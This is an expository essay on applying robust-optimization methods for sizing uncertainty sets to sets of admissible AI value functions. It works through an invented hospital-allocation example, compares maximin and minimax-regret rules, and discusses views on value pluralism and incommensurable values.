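# Sizing a set of admissible AI value functions: which rules from robust optimization carry over

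## What an uncertainty set is, and what changes when its members are value functions

Robust optimization is a branch of operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as how to plan production, design a bridge or divide an investment. It is used when a decision depends on a number nobody knows exactly. The analyst chooses a set of values the number might take, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the best decision that remains acceptable for every value in it. This doesn't require guessing the number or assigning a probability to each value.

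Some AI researchers use the same mathematics for a different unknown, which is what an AI system should be trying to achieve. The members of the set are then value functions, which score outcomes by how good they are. (In reinforcement learning, the term usually means expected future reward instead.) The value functions that a system must take into account form its admissible set, and somebody has to decide how large that set should be. Operations research has well-developed rules for sizing uncertainty sets, but they were made for loads, prices and demands, and each relies on facts about such quantities that may not hold for values.

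### The robust problem

An ordinary optimization problem has a decision x, a cost f(x) to keep low, and constraints that x must satisfy. Suppose a constraint contains an uncertain number u, such as next year's demand. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, write the robust version in essentially this form:

minimise f(x) subject to g(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U

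Here U is the uncertainty set. Uncertainty in the cost itself can be handled the same way. The analyst adds a variable t and minimises it, requiring that the cost stay at or below t for every u in U. The solution is the decision with the lowest worst-case cost.

*A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) gives three basic assumptions behind this set-up. The decision maker fixes x before the actual data become known. No constraint may be violated when the data fall inside U. The decision maker is fully responsible for the consequences when, and only when, the data fall inside U. Under the third assumption, whoever draws the boundary of U decides in which cases the decision maker is responsible.

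The classic demonstration comes from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*. They considered a truss, a frame of thin bars joined at nodes, designed to be as stiff as possible under one expected load. Compliance measures how far a truss gives way under a load, so lower is better. The optimal design had a compliance of 1 under the expected load, but a force one tenth as strong, applied elsewhere, raised the compliance more than 3,000-fold. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then replaced the single load with a set of loads, the smallest ellipsoid containing both the expected load and every small load up to a tenth of its strength. The new design had a compliance of at most 1.003 under the small loads and 1.0024 under the expected load, only 0.24% higher than the original design's.

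Protecting against a larger uncertainty set often worsens the expected result. In the first example used by Bertsimas and colleagues, an investor maximises expected return while requiring that the portfolio lose no money under any combination of asset returns in the set. As a rough rule, a larger set lowers both the expected return and the chance of loss. A single parameter usually controls the set's size. It may be the radius of an ellipsoid around the nominal value (the single best estimate), or a budget of uncertainty, which limits how many coefficients can take their worst values at once. At zero, the set contains only the nominal value, and the problem reduces to the ordinary one. Increasing the parameter can never improve the guaranteed result, because any decision that withstands the larger set also withstands the smaller one. The choice of size therefore determines much of the decision's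 caution before the problem is solved.

The worst-case principle is older than robust optimization. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, traces it to Abraham Wald's work in statistical decision theory in the 1940s. The first published study in robust optimization was Soyster's short 1973 note, *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, which defined the feasible decisions by requiring one set to lie inside another. Soyster's model protects against every coefficient taking its worst value at once, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski later described it as the most conservative version of the approach. Little work followed until the late 1990s, when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and in parallel Laurent El Ghaoui and co-workers, showed that less extreme uncertainty sets give problems that computers can solve efficiently.

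Ben-Tal and Nemirovski were mainly concerned with uncertainty in the constraints, and referred readers to economics, statistics and decision theory for uncertainty in the objective. Uncertainty about values is uncertainty in the objective. Introducing the variable t turns it into uncertainty in a constraint, so the algebra carries over, but the reasons for choosing one size of set over another may not.

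### Value functions as members of the set

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is associated with the general case for leaving an AI system's objective open. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) summarises his argument that advanced systems should act as decision makers who are uncertain about human values, and that treating an objective as fully specified leads to systematic misalignment. One formal version is the assistance game, a cooperative problem in which the system has incomplete information about a person's preferences. Either a set of admissible value functions or a probability distribution can represent that incomplete information.

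Most early robust work on sequential decisions concerned uncertainty about how the world responds to actions. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, turned to the reward function, which plays the part of the value function in that setting. They point out that nobody can observe a reward function directly outside very simple cases, and that people find it extremely hard to put precise numbers on the strength of their preferences. So they let the reward function be any member of a feasible set, which can be based on an expert's prior bounds, people's answers to questions, or observed behaviour.

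Write π for a policy (a rule for acting), r for a value function, R for the admissible set, and V(π, r) for the total score of the policy under that function. The robust problem becomes:

max over π of min over r in R of V(π, r)

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, stresses a convenient property of this problem. When r depends only on the current situation s and the action a, and the analyst knows how the world responds to actions, the score is a weighted sum:

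V(π, r) = Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a)

The weight μ(s, a) measures how often the policy leads to situation s and takes action a there, counting later occasions less. The policy determines the weights and r gives the scores, so V is linear in r. For a finite list of value functions, finding the maximin policy is then a linear program, which is one of the easiest kinds of optimization problem. The program maximises t, subject to the policy scoring at least t under each function on the list. Uncertainty about how the world responds lacks this linear structure and needs stronger assumptions.

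Linearity also affects what "size" means. If a policy scores 90 under one value function and 20 under another, it scores 55 under their average, so a compromise between members can never score a policy lower than the worst member does. Gorissen and colleagues state that, for linear problems in general, replacing a set with its convex hull, which adds every weighted average of its members, leaves the robust solution unchanged. The number of value functions on a list is therefore a poor guide to the list's size, because three functions that disagree sharply can require more caution than three hundred similar ones.

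This equivalence no longer holds if the system can observe its scores as it acts. Grand-Clément gives an example with one situation and two actions, where one value function gives 1 to the first action and 0 to the second, and the other function does the reverse. A system that sees no scores does best by tossing a coin at every step. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, this guarantees an expected total of 5. A system that sees its first score knows which function applies, and can expect 9.5. Adding a compromise function that gives one half to both actions lowers the guarantee back to 5, because under that function there is nothing useful to learn. So whether adding "moderate" value functions lowers the guarantee depends on whether the system will ever find out which function is right.

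### Two rules and a hospital budget

Two decision rules recur in this literature. Maximin, the rule in the formula above, selects the policy whose worst score over the set is highest. Minimax regret starts from a comparison. The regret of a policy under r is the gap between its score and the score of the best available policy under the same r:

regret(π, r) = [max over π′ of V(π′, r)] − V(π, r)

The rule then selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret over all r in R. Regan and Boutilier credit the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

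An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A health authority uses an AI system to allocate hospital care across a region. Policy A concentrates money on the treatments that save the most years of life. Policy B guarantees every patient and every district the same basic standard. Policy C is a mixture. The authority's advisers cannot agree on what makes an allocation good, so they keep three value functions: r₁ scores the years of life gained, r₂ scores how the sickest patients fare, and r₃ scores how even access is between districts. We assume for now that a point means the same on all three scales.

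| Policy | r₁: years of life | r₂: sickest patients | r₃: even access | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 75 | 45 | 55 | 45 | 15 |

Maximin selects B, whose worst score is 60. Regret is measured against the best available score, which is 90 under r₁ (from A) and 60 under both r₂ and r₃ (from B). A falls 40 points short under r₂, B falls 30 short under r₁, and C falls at most 15 short under any of the three, so minimax regret selects C. Randomizing among the policies improves neither the best worst-case score nor the smallest maximum regret.

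Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because maximin optimises against the worst conceivable scoring and so tends to be conservative. Regret penalises a policy for a low score only where another policy would have done better by the same function. It also gives a simple guarantee that, whichever of the three functions is right, no available policy beats C by more than 15 points.

Regret has its own drawback, which is that it depends on which policies are available. If A is removed, the best score under r₁ drops to 75 and B's largest regret falls to 15, level with C's, although nothing about B or C has changed. Maximin avoids this but can pass up better scores outside the worst case. It would treat B and a hypothetical policy scoring 80, 60 and 60 as equally good, since their worst scores match. Gorissen and colleagues report a fix due to Iancu and Trichakis, which is to choose, among the policies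 with the best worst case, one that also does best at the nominal value.

Enlarging the set can change the choice under both rules, but at different points. With r₁ as the only member, both select A. Adding r₃ changes the maximin choice to B, while minimax regret still selects A, whose largest regret is only 10. Adding r₂ as well changes the minimax regret choice to C, and removing r₃ would then change neither choice. Under the full set, the maximin choice scores 30 points below A on r₁, and the minimax regret choice scores 15 below. If the authority uses minimax regret, an adviser who gets r₂ removed from the full set changes its choice from C to A without altering the optimization. Under maximin, the same removal leaves the choice at B.

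In machine learning the set is more often a ball than a list. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest taking every utility function whose parameters lie within a distance d₀ of an estimate, assuming that the true one differs from it by at most a known tolerance. Choosing that tolerance is again the sizing problem. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply minimax regret to a ball around the scores of a reward model, which is a model trained on human comparisons to rate an AI system's outputs. Their solution follows the estimated scores as the radius shrinks and approaches an equal probability for every possible response as it grows, so the estimates lose their influence on the choice.

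### What the sizing rules take for granted

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski name the reasons an engineer may lack exact data. The number may lie in the future, like the load on a bridge, or it may exist today but resist exact measurement, like the stiffness of a material. Sometimes the data are exact and the builder cannot carry out the plan exactly, which amounts to the same thing. In all these cases there is a definite fact that the set tries to capture, and the sizing rules lean on that fact and on several others. Anyone who wants to apply such a rule to value functions has seven assumptions to check:

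1. A true value exists, so that the set either contains it or misses it.
2. Data bear on that value, so that observations can rule candidates out, as the hypothesis tests do from which *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) builds its sets.
3. Outcomes later reveal the value, so that somebody can compare the set with what happened and correct it.
4. The adversary, the imagined opponent who picks the worst member of the set, stays inside the set and does not react to the decision in ways the model leaves out.
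5. The parameter stays put, or at least does not move because of the decision, whereas Wang and colleagues describe training in which optimising a language model changes its responses and with them the places where the reward model has to extrapolate.
6. Probabilities have a frequency meaning, so that "95 per cent coverage" describes how often sets built in the same way would contain the true value.
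7. All members share one unit, so that a score of 20 under r₂ really is worse than a score of 60 under r₁.

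## How operations research chooses the size of a set

Operations researchers have five main ways of sizing an uncertainty set. They can limit how many errors may occur at once, build the set from past data, draw its members at random, test several sizes on held-out data, or plot lost performance against protection and choose a point on the curve. Each method relies on only some of the seven assumptions. Several also need conditions that are not among the seven, most importantly that errors are independent of one another.

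### A budget for errors

The joint worst case in Soyster's model rarely happens when there are many coefficients. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a way to protect against less. Take a constraint with n uncertain coefficients:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b

Each coefficient aⱼ has a nominal value āⱼ and may lie up to dⱼ above or below it. The analyst picks a budget of uncertainty Γ between 0 and n and requires

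ā₁x₁ + ā₂x₂ + … + āₙxₙ + β(x, Γ) ≤ b

The protection term β(x, Γ) is the largest increase in the left-hand side that any Γ of the coefficients can cause together. For a given decision x, it equals the sum of the Γ largest products dⱼ|xⱼ|. If Γ is 2.5, it equals the two largest products plus half of the third. With Γ = n, the constraint is the same as in Soyster's model. If the original problem is a linear program, the protected one is too.

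If no more than Γ coefficients depart from their nominal values, the constraint holds with certainty. If more of them do, it will probably still hold. Bertsimas and Sim proved that when the errors are independent of one another and symmetric around the nominal values,

chance of violation ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n)

For a chance of 1%, this formula gives a budget of about 3.03√n, or 43 coefficients out of 200. Bertsimas and Sim also derived a tighter bound, under which it is enough to protect about 34 coefficients out of 200, or about 105 out of 2,000. With only 5 coefficients, all 5 need protection.

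The square root appears because independent errors partly cancel, so their net effect typically grows with √n, while the worst case grows with n. The constraint can therefore hold reliably even when the set doesn't contain the true coefficients. Suppose each of the 200 coefficients always lies at one end of its range or the other, with even odds. The true coefficients then require a budget of 200 every time, so they never fall inside the set with Γ = 34, yet the constraint holds more than 99% of the time. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* makes the general point that a set can give 99% protection while being much smaller than one that contains the parameter 99% of the time. A bound of this kind shows that one particular total is safe, not that the set contains the true parameter.

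Bertsimas and Sim tested the budget on a knapsack problem, in which a planner fills a container of limited capacity with the most valuable selection of items. Each of the 200 available items could weigh up to 10% more or less than stated. Without protection, the best selection was worth 5,592. Full protection cut that to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. A budget of about 37 items reduced the value by only 1.54% and kept the chance of overloading the container below 0.57%. Moving from that budget to full protection would give up almost another 4% of the value to remove the remaining risk. These losses are called the price of robustness. Measuring them requires a nominal value, which a set of value functions may not have.

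*Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet, 2021) showed that the exponential bound holds for independent errors even if they aren't symmetric, as long as each stays within its range and averages zero. The nominal value must therefore be right on average. Dropping independence weakens the bound much more, to exp(−Γ²/2n²). Limiting the risk to 1% would then take a budget of about 3n, though there are only n coefficients. Even at Γ = n, the formula only limits the risk to 61%, although the real risk there is zero because the set contains every possible value. So if nothing is known about how the errors are related, the bound can't justify any budget below n at a risk a cautious planner would accept.

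The same paper extends the rule from budgets to any convex set. The errors are first rescaled so that each runs from −1 to 1. If they are independent, and the largest ball around the nominal value that fits inside the set has radius r, the chance of violation is at most exp(−r²/2). For a budgeted set, r is at least Γ/√n, which gives Bertsimas and Sim's formula. For a ball, r is its radius, so a radius of 3.03 limits the chance of violation to about 1%, regardless of the number of coefficients.

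### When many errors have one source

Errors often have causes in common. The costs of 200 delivery routes all rise with the price of fuel, and it would be wrong to treat them as 200 separate risks. Bertsimas and Sim dealt with this by writing each coefficient as its nominal value plus the effects of K underlying sources:

aⱼ = āⱼ + η₁g₁ⱼ + η₂g₂ⱼ + … + η_K g_Kⱼ

Each η is an independent random number between −1 and 1, and gₖⱼ measures how far source k moves coefficient j at full strength. The budget now limits how many sources can take their worst values at once. The bound has the same form, with K in place of n.

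This substitution matters a great deal for value functions. Suppose the health authority scores each allocation as a weighted sum over 200 kinds of outcome, such as a hip replacement or a month's delay in diagnosing cancer. Each weight is a value judgement that could be wrong. If the 200 errors were independent, protecting against 34 of them would keep the risk below 1%. But suppose the weights come from four outlooks: how far to favour the young over the old, the sickest over the greatest total benefit, equal access over efficiency, and patients' wishes over medical need. Each outlook governs 50 weights and moves them all together, so K is 4. For a 1% risk, the formula then gives a budget of about 6 sources, which is more than the four that exist. The authority therefore has to protect against all four at full strength, just as it would without a budget.

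Using the wrong count can make the margin too small. Suppose each weight is worth one point to the chosen policy, and each outlook is equally likely to lie at either end of its range. An analyst who counts 200 independent judgements leaves a margin of 34 points, but a single outlook moves the score by 50. The policy loses 200 points if all four outlooks are unfavourable, and 100 if three are unfavourable and one is favourable. These cases make up 5 of the 16 equally likely combinations, so the margin fails 31% of the time, rather than the less than 1% expected if the 200 judgements were independent. A margin of 150 points, enough for three outlooks, still fails when all four are unfavourable, which happens 6.25% of the time. This calculation also treats the outlooks as independent, although somebody who favours the sickest may well favour equal access too.

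Bertsimas and colleagues give a check that would expose the mistake after the decision, without referring to the set. It uses the margin m that the decision leaves at the nominal values and the exposure e, which is the square root of the sum of the squared effects that each independent source has on the constraint. The chance of violation is at most exp(−m²/2e²). With a margin of 34 points and 200 independent judgements, e is about 14 and the bound is 5.6%. With four outlooks, e is 100 and the bound is 94%, which gives no assurance. Someone judging a set that others chose can run this check from the decision, the nominal values and a list of sources.

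Listing the sources is the difficult part. A company can study past prices to see which costs move together, but a list of value judgements has no natural length. Splitting 200 of them into 2,000 finer ones would cut the protected share from 17% to about 5%, even though nobody's values had changed. So a budget on value judgements needs an argument about how many independent ways they could be wrong, rather than a count of the entries in the value function.

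A budget has no effect when each uncertain number is in a different constraint, because cancellation helps only when the uncertain numbers enter the same sum. Roos and den Hertog (2018), in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, point out that robust optimization treats constraints one at a time. Suppose the authority sets a minimum standard for each of ten patient groups and is unsure where each minimum should lie. It might set a budget by assuming that at most three minimums are at their highest. Any of the ten could be among those three, so each constraint must still allow for its own highest minimum, and the result is the same as with no budget.

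The guarantee that holds with certainty covers up to Γ errors and needs only a nominal value and a range for each coefficient. The probabilistic guarantee also assumes that the nominal values are right on average, the sources of error are independent and known, their probabilities describe real frequencies, and all the effects add up in one unit. Both guarantees assume that the decision doesn't affect the errors. Budgets that vary with the decision are meant to relax this assumption.

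### A set built from past data

Past data on the uncertain parameter can determine both the shape and the size of the set. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* starts from past values drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A hypothesis test rejects any candidate distribution whose mismatch with the data exceeds a threshold. The remaining candidates form a confidence region, which contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α. For each direction in which a decision could be exposed, the analyst finds the loss that has at most a probability ε of being exceeded under the worst distribution in the region. The analyst then builds the uncertainty set so that its worst-case loss in each direction is at least that large. With probability at least 1 − α over the data, any decision that satisfies the constraint for every value in the set will also satisfy it with probability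 at least 1 − ε under the true distribution.

The size still depends on the choice of test. One of the paper's examples uses two-dimensional data and α = 10%. With 100 observations, a general-purpose inequality gives a radius of 3.814 for the uncertainty about the mean. A bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to find the threshold, gives 0.262, about a fifteenth as large. With 50 observations, the inequality gives no finite radius, while the bootstrap gives 0.382. The bootstrap is only approximately valid, though statisticians have long experience with its accuracy.

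More data shrink these sets toward a limit that is larger than a single point. The limit depends on ε and the spread of the true distribution, because next month's demand will vary however well we know its distribution. These sets are therefore an awkward model of ignorance about one fixed value function, since better evidence should in principle eliminate that ignorance.

This approach requires a record of past values of the parameter, drawn independently from the same distribution as the next value. Some tests also require the parameter to have independent components or a known list of possible values. Applying the approach to value functions would require a record of previous true value functions, which no health authority has. Health authorities have people's answers and choices, which are a different kind of evidence.

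### Random draws

Another method skips the description of the set altogether. The analyst draws N values of the parameter at random and finds the best decision that satisfies the constraint for all of them. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, worked out how far such a decision can be trusted on values nobody drew. If the decision has d variables and the constraints are convex in it, the probability β that the decision violates more than a fraction ε of all possible constraints satisfies

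β ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i draws out of N. The result rests on the fact that at most d of the draws determine the solution: removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. The decision therefore passed the remaining draws without having been shaped by them, which is evidence that it would pass most new ones. For a class of problems in which exactly d draws always matter, the formula is exact and can't be improved.

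With ten decision variables, ε = 1% and β = 0.00001, the analyst needs 2,942 draws. Tolerating a 5% chance of violation reduces this to 581, and tolerating only 0.1% raises it to 29,513. The formula doesn't depend on the number of uncertain parameters. The draws must be independent of each other, but the parameters need not be.

For the hospital, the method would draw value functions at random and look for the mixture of policies A, B and C with the highest guaranteed score, meaning the lowest score the mixture gets under any function drawn. Two proportions determine the mixture and the guaranteed score is a third variable, so d is 3. At the same levels of risk and confidence, 1,650 draws are enough for the guaranteed score to hold for 99% of the value functions, weighted by the sampling distribution.

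The meaning of the result depends on that last condition, which Bertsimas and colleagues list among the method's limitations because the sampling distribution should be close to a true one that may be unknown. For value functions, the condition could be an advantage, because Campi and Garatti allow the probability to express the "relative importance" of different cases instead of how often they occur. On this reading, the value functions that fall below the guaranteed score carry at most 1% of the total importance. The confidence level β keeps its ordinary meaning, because a computer actually makes the draws. No true value function is needed, though somebody has to assign the importance. (Drawing people instead of parameters is also possible but has its own problems.) The bound limits only the share of violations, not their severity, so a value function with half a per cent of the importance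 could score very badly under a decision that fully meets the guarantee.

A larger sample also has the opposite effect here from the one it has in the previous method. In a linear problem, using the draws as the set is equivalent to using their convex hull, which more draws can only enlarge. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* observes that the hull eventually covers everything the distribution allows, whereas more data shrink a confidence region. Collecting a larger sample therefore makes a system more cautious if the set is built from draws and bolder if it is a confidence region.

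The method assumes convex constraints, independent draws and a distribution that the decision doesn't affect. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) extends it to non-convex problems. The draws also need a common unit if they have to share one guaranteed score, as in the hospital example, but not if each has its own pass mark.

### Held-out data

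A more empirical approach is to split the data, solve the robust problem on one part with several candidate sizes, and keep the size whose decision performs best on the other part. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* borrows such model-selection techniques from machine learning to choose among its sets and to tune α and ε. In its tests on portfolios and queues, these techniques often identified a good set.

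The two parts must stay separate because the paper's basic guarantee requires the analyst to fix ε without looking at the data. If the analyst uses the same data to build the set and to select the most favourable risk levels for several constraints, the guarantee in general holds with much lower probability than the stated 1 − α. A stronger theorem restores the guarantee for most of the paper's sets, but not for tuning in general.

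Held-out tuning works without a formula for the distribution or an assumption that errors are independent, but it needs a score that measures what matters, recorded for cases that resemble future ones. A retailer can compare the stock it would have ordered with what customers then bought. To tune a set of value functions in the same way, the authority would need a trustworthy measure of how good each allocation was. But the quality of the allocations is in dispute, and using one adviser's value function as the measure would tune the set to that adviser.

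### A curve of cost against protection

In the remaining method, the analyst solves the problem for many set sizes and plots the objective value of each solution against the protection it gives. The decision maker then chooses a size from the curve. The knapsack figures above are three points on such a curve.

In their 2011 survey, Bertsimas and colleagues drew one for an investor who wants to avoid losing money. They used 300 monthly returns on ten share and bond indices and solved the problem for 200 sizes of each of three types of set, including an ellipsoid and a budgeted set. Solving all 600 problems took less than ten minutes. Calculating the lowest possible chance of loss exactly took more than five hours for eight points, and lowered the chance of loss by at most two or three percentage points compared with the better robust portfolios.

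They then altered every return at random, by up to 1% in one test and up to 2% in another, and measured how the portfolios performed. The budgeted set had looked too cautious on the original data, but its curve hardly moved. The ellipsoid's curve shifted noticeably, and the exact solutions worsened most, with the chance of loss rising by as much as five or six percentage points in the 1% test. In the 2% test, some robust portfolio beat the exact solution at every point. A size chosen from a single curve may therefore be right only for the data behind it, so redrawing the curve with slightly different inputs is a useful check before relying on it.

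Roos and den Hertog measure protection by the expected total amount by which a decision violates its constraints, under the worst of a range of plausible distributions, rather than by a probability. In some problems from a standard linear programming library, full protection against 1% deviations in the data worsened the objective value by over 4%, while removing more than half of the expected violation worsened it by only 0.1%. They also prove that the trade-off curve between expected violation and objective value is convex, so each further unit of violation removed worsens the objective by at least as much as the one before.

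A decision maker can also start by setting how much worse than the nominal optimum the result may be. "Light robustness", an approach that Roos and den Hertog credit to Fischetti and Monaci, then finds the solution within that limit that has the smallest weighted sum of constraint violations. This suits somebody who knows how much loss they can accept better than what risk they face. But adding violations requires a common scale. If the constraints have no clear interpretation, Roos and den Hertog suggest rescaling each so that its nominal limit equals 1. That convention is harmless for deliveries, but for value functions it would determine how much each one counts.

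Choosing a set's size from a curve of loss against protection requires a nominal value from which to measure the loss, a measure of protection, and units for both. If the curve shows protection as a probability of violation, it also depends on the assumptions of the method used to obtain that probability.

### The rules and their assumptions

In the table below, "yes" means that a rule loses its usual justification if the assumption is false. The numbered rows are the seven assumptions listed earlier, and the last row lists anything else that particular rules need.

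| | Budget Γ | Set from past data | Random draws | Held-out data | Cost–protection curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What fixes the size | Independent sources and tolerated risk | Data, choice of test and tolerated risk | Decision variables, tolerated risk and confidence | Best result on unused data | Decision maker's choice of a point |
| 1. A true value exists | Yes | Yes | No, if probabilities express importance | Yes | Yes, if the protection axis shows a risk |
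| 2. Data bear on it | No, but the ranges need a basis | Yes | No, if probabilities express importance | Yes | Only if data supply the risk |
| 3. Outcomes reveal it | No, except to check the ranges | Yes, for past values | No | Yes | Only if data supply the risk |
| 4. No unmodelled reaction by an adversary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The decision does not move the parameter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
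| 6. Probabilities are frequencies | For the risk bound only | Yes | No, if they express importance | Yes | Yes, if the protection axis shows a risk |
| 7. One shared unit | Yes | Yes, within a constraint | Only if draws share one guaranteed score | Yes | Yes |
| Also needed | Nominal value; for the risk bound, one that is right on average and independent sources | Independent observations from one distribution | Convex constraints; independent draws | Future cases like past ones; a trustworthy score | Nominal value |

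## Decide what membership in the set means

An engineer includes a load in the uncertainty set because the bridge might have to carry it. A value function can be included for different reasons. Take r₂, the function in the hospital example that scores how the sickest patients fare. The health authority may believe that one value function is correct and that r₂ could be the one, so each member of the set is a guess. Or it may include r₂ because some of the people it serves hold those values, whether or not anybody is right. It may also think that r₁, r₂ and r₃ are all acceptable ways to rank the allocations and that no fact makes one better than the others.

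The optimization is the same in all three cases and selects the same policy. But the cases differ in the harm a wrong size does, what "95% coverage" could mean, and whether the authority may drop r₂ because protecting the sickest patients is expensive. The authority therefore has to decide what membership means before it picks a sizing rule.

### Guesses at one true function

Preference robust optimization, a branch of operations research, treats each function in the set as a guess at a person's true utility function. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage consider a person whose utility function is only partly known. They keep every function consistent with certain criteria, such as risk aversion or a preference for some lotteries over others, and look for the decision with the best worst case across those functions.

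Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility*, explicitly assume that the decision maker has a true utility function u* and prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility under u* is higher. Only the modeller's information about u* is incomplete. Each time the decision maker chooses between two gambles, the modeller discards the functions that conflict with the choice. Because the worst case over a large set can be excessively cautious, Zhang and colleagues then take a central point of the remaining set as the nominal estimate and adjust how much weight deviations from it receive. These steps all depend on u*, since the choices are evidence about it, the central point estimates it, and a less cautious weighting accepts more risk of being wrong about it.

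There is a good case for this view. People sometimes discover they had misjudged what they wanted, which suggests there was something to misjudge. Mousseau (2005), in *A general framework for constructive learning preference elicitation*, describes a "descriptivist" approach on which people already have a definite view of how any two options compare, and their answers vary only because the questioning distorts them. This seems reasonable for a saver with a steady attitude to financial losses. It can also apply to disputes between people. Two advisers who argue about whether the sickest patients should come first usually give each other reasons, as they would if one of them were mistaken.

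### Values that people hold

In other disputes, people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. The French Post once had to compare fifteen bids to build a prototype package-sorting machine, using twelve criteria that included cost, speed, noise and trust in the supplier. Roy, who helped with the choice, reports in *Robustness for Operations Research and Decision Aiding* that the technical, personnel, sales and finance managers disagreed about the role each criterion should play. After an initial screening left nine bids, the analysts ran the comparison under many combinations of weights and vetoes rather than looking for the correct weights. A veto lets a very poor result on one criterion count decisively against a bid. Each run produced a shortlist.

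Three bids appeared on no shortlist, and one appeared on almost every shortlist. The analysts could therefore recommend that one for a single prototype without settling the managers' disagreement. For two prototypes, they recommended adding either a seventh bid or one of a group of three that were hard to compare with it. Roy writes that this choice depended on the decision maker's values.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a similar case for AI systems that serve many people. They object that the usual techniques combine different people's preferences and so overlook how contested and plural human values are. They propose that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate the standards it should meet, partly out of respect for people as individuals. A set can preserve differences that an average would hide. If half the region's residents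 hold r₁ and half hold r₂, the average of the two functions may not match any resident's values.

Deciding who belongs in such a set means deciding who has a claim to be considered, which data about patients or treatments can't settle. Some factual questions remain, such as whether r₂ accurately describes what a particular adviser cares about. The authority might reasonably surround each person's function with a small set of guesses about what that person cares about. Narrowing those guesses doesn't remove anybody from the larger set.

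### Rankings that no fact decides between

Roy had gone further in *Decision science or decision-aid science?* (1993), which argues that operations research models can scarcely be said to describe a reality independent of the people involved, because those people help create what the analyst wants to describe from outside. On Roy's "constructivist" path, a model supplies working hypotheses for a recommendation. Roy's later paper on robustness adds that the weights on different criteria often don't refer to any objective reality.

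According to Mousseau, research on decision making suggests that people have no ready-made values for most options and form their preferences when they have to compare them, partly through the analyst's questions. "True" parameter values therefore need not exist, but a set of plausible values is still useful for reasoning and for testing recommendations. If a recommendation conflicts with the person's views, the person and the analyst can revise the set. Two models that fit the person's answers equally well are equivalent only if the person agrees that they are, which Mousseau says is rare.

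Philosophers have reached a similar position by studying hard choices. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose the authority can't rank policy A against policy B, and then A's score for years of life rises from 90 to 91. If A and B had been equally good, A would now be better, yet the authority may find the choice just as hard. This counts against the view that they were equally good, but it doesn't rule out ignorance, because someone who doesn't know which policy is better would also find the choice just as hard after a one-point improvement. Chang argues in the New Statesman that the difficulty would remain even if we fully knew our values, because they have no common unit of measurement.

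Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws the same conclusion for AI from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, holding that there are no correct weights for a system to find. John Broome instead attributes such cases to vagueness. On that view, each permissible ranking can be seen as one acceptable way of making "better" precise. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, also treat uncertainty about what an AI system should do as a problem of vagueness, though they draw on Chang.

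A person may select two options because their values conflict or because they can't tell the options apart. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) separate these cases in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In one example, a person has two utility functions. One option scores 9.47 and 3.05 under them, and another scores 9.1 and 8.88. The person selects both because each scores higher under one function. A person with a single utility function might also select both options if their scores were too close to distinguish. Sharper judgement would solve that problem but wouldn't settle a conflict between two functions. A person may also be undecided about facts, and *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecision in beliefs from indecision in tastes. If the authority can't choose because it doesn't know how many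 years a treatment adds, it needs a clinical trial, and the treatment's effect belongs in an ordinary uncertainty set.

Permissible rankings also suggest a different decision rule. In Isaac Levi's account of unresolved conflict, an option is admissible if it is best under at least one permissible ranking. For the hospital, this admits A, which is best under r₁, and B, which is best under r₂ and r₃. It excludes C, the policy that minimax regret selects, because C is best under none of them. C becomes admissible if the authority also permits a compromise that gives r₁ 55% of the weight and r₂ 45%, since C then scores 61.5, ahead of B at 60 and A at 58.5. Such compromises never change the maximin choice, but the authority can't ignore them if it uses Levi's rule.

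The case for permissible rankings depends on whether more knowledge and reflection would settle which ranking is right. If they would, the rankings are guesses about where reflection would end. Nobody has a decisive test for this, and the system can't be relied on to find out. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built on multi-objective optimisation are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. The people who assemble the set should therefore record why they included each function.

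### What a wrong size does

If the members are guesses at the correct value function, a set that is too small may leave that function out. If the authority keeps only r₁ and r₃ and r₂ turns out to be correct, the minimax regret choice falls 40 points short, although the calculated maximum was 10. A set that is too large contains the correct function but leads to worse performance than necessary. If r₁ is correct and the authority applies maximin to all three functions, it chooses B and gives up 30 points for protection it didn't need. Better evidence could in principle correct either mistake.

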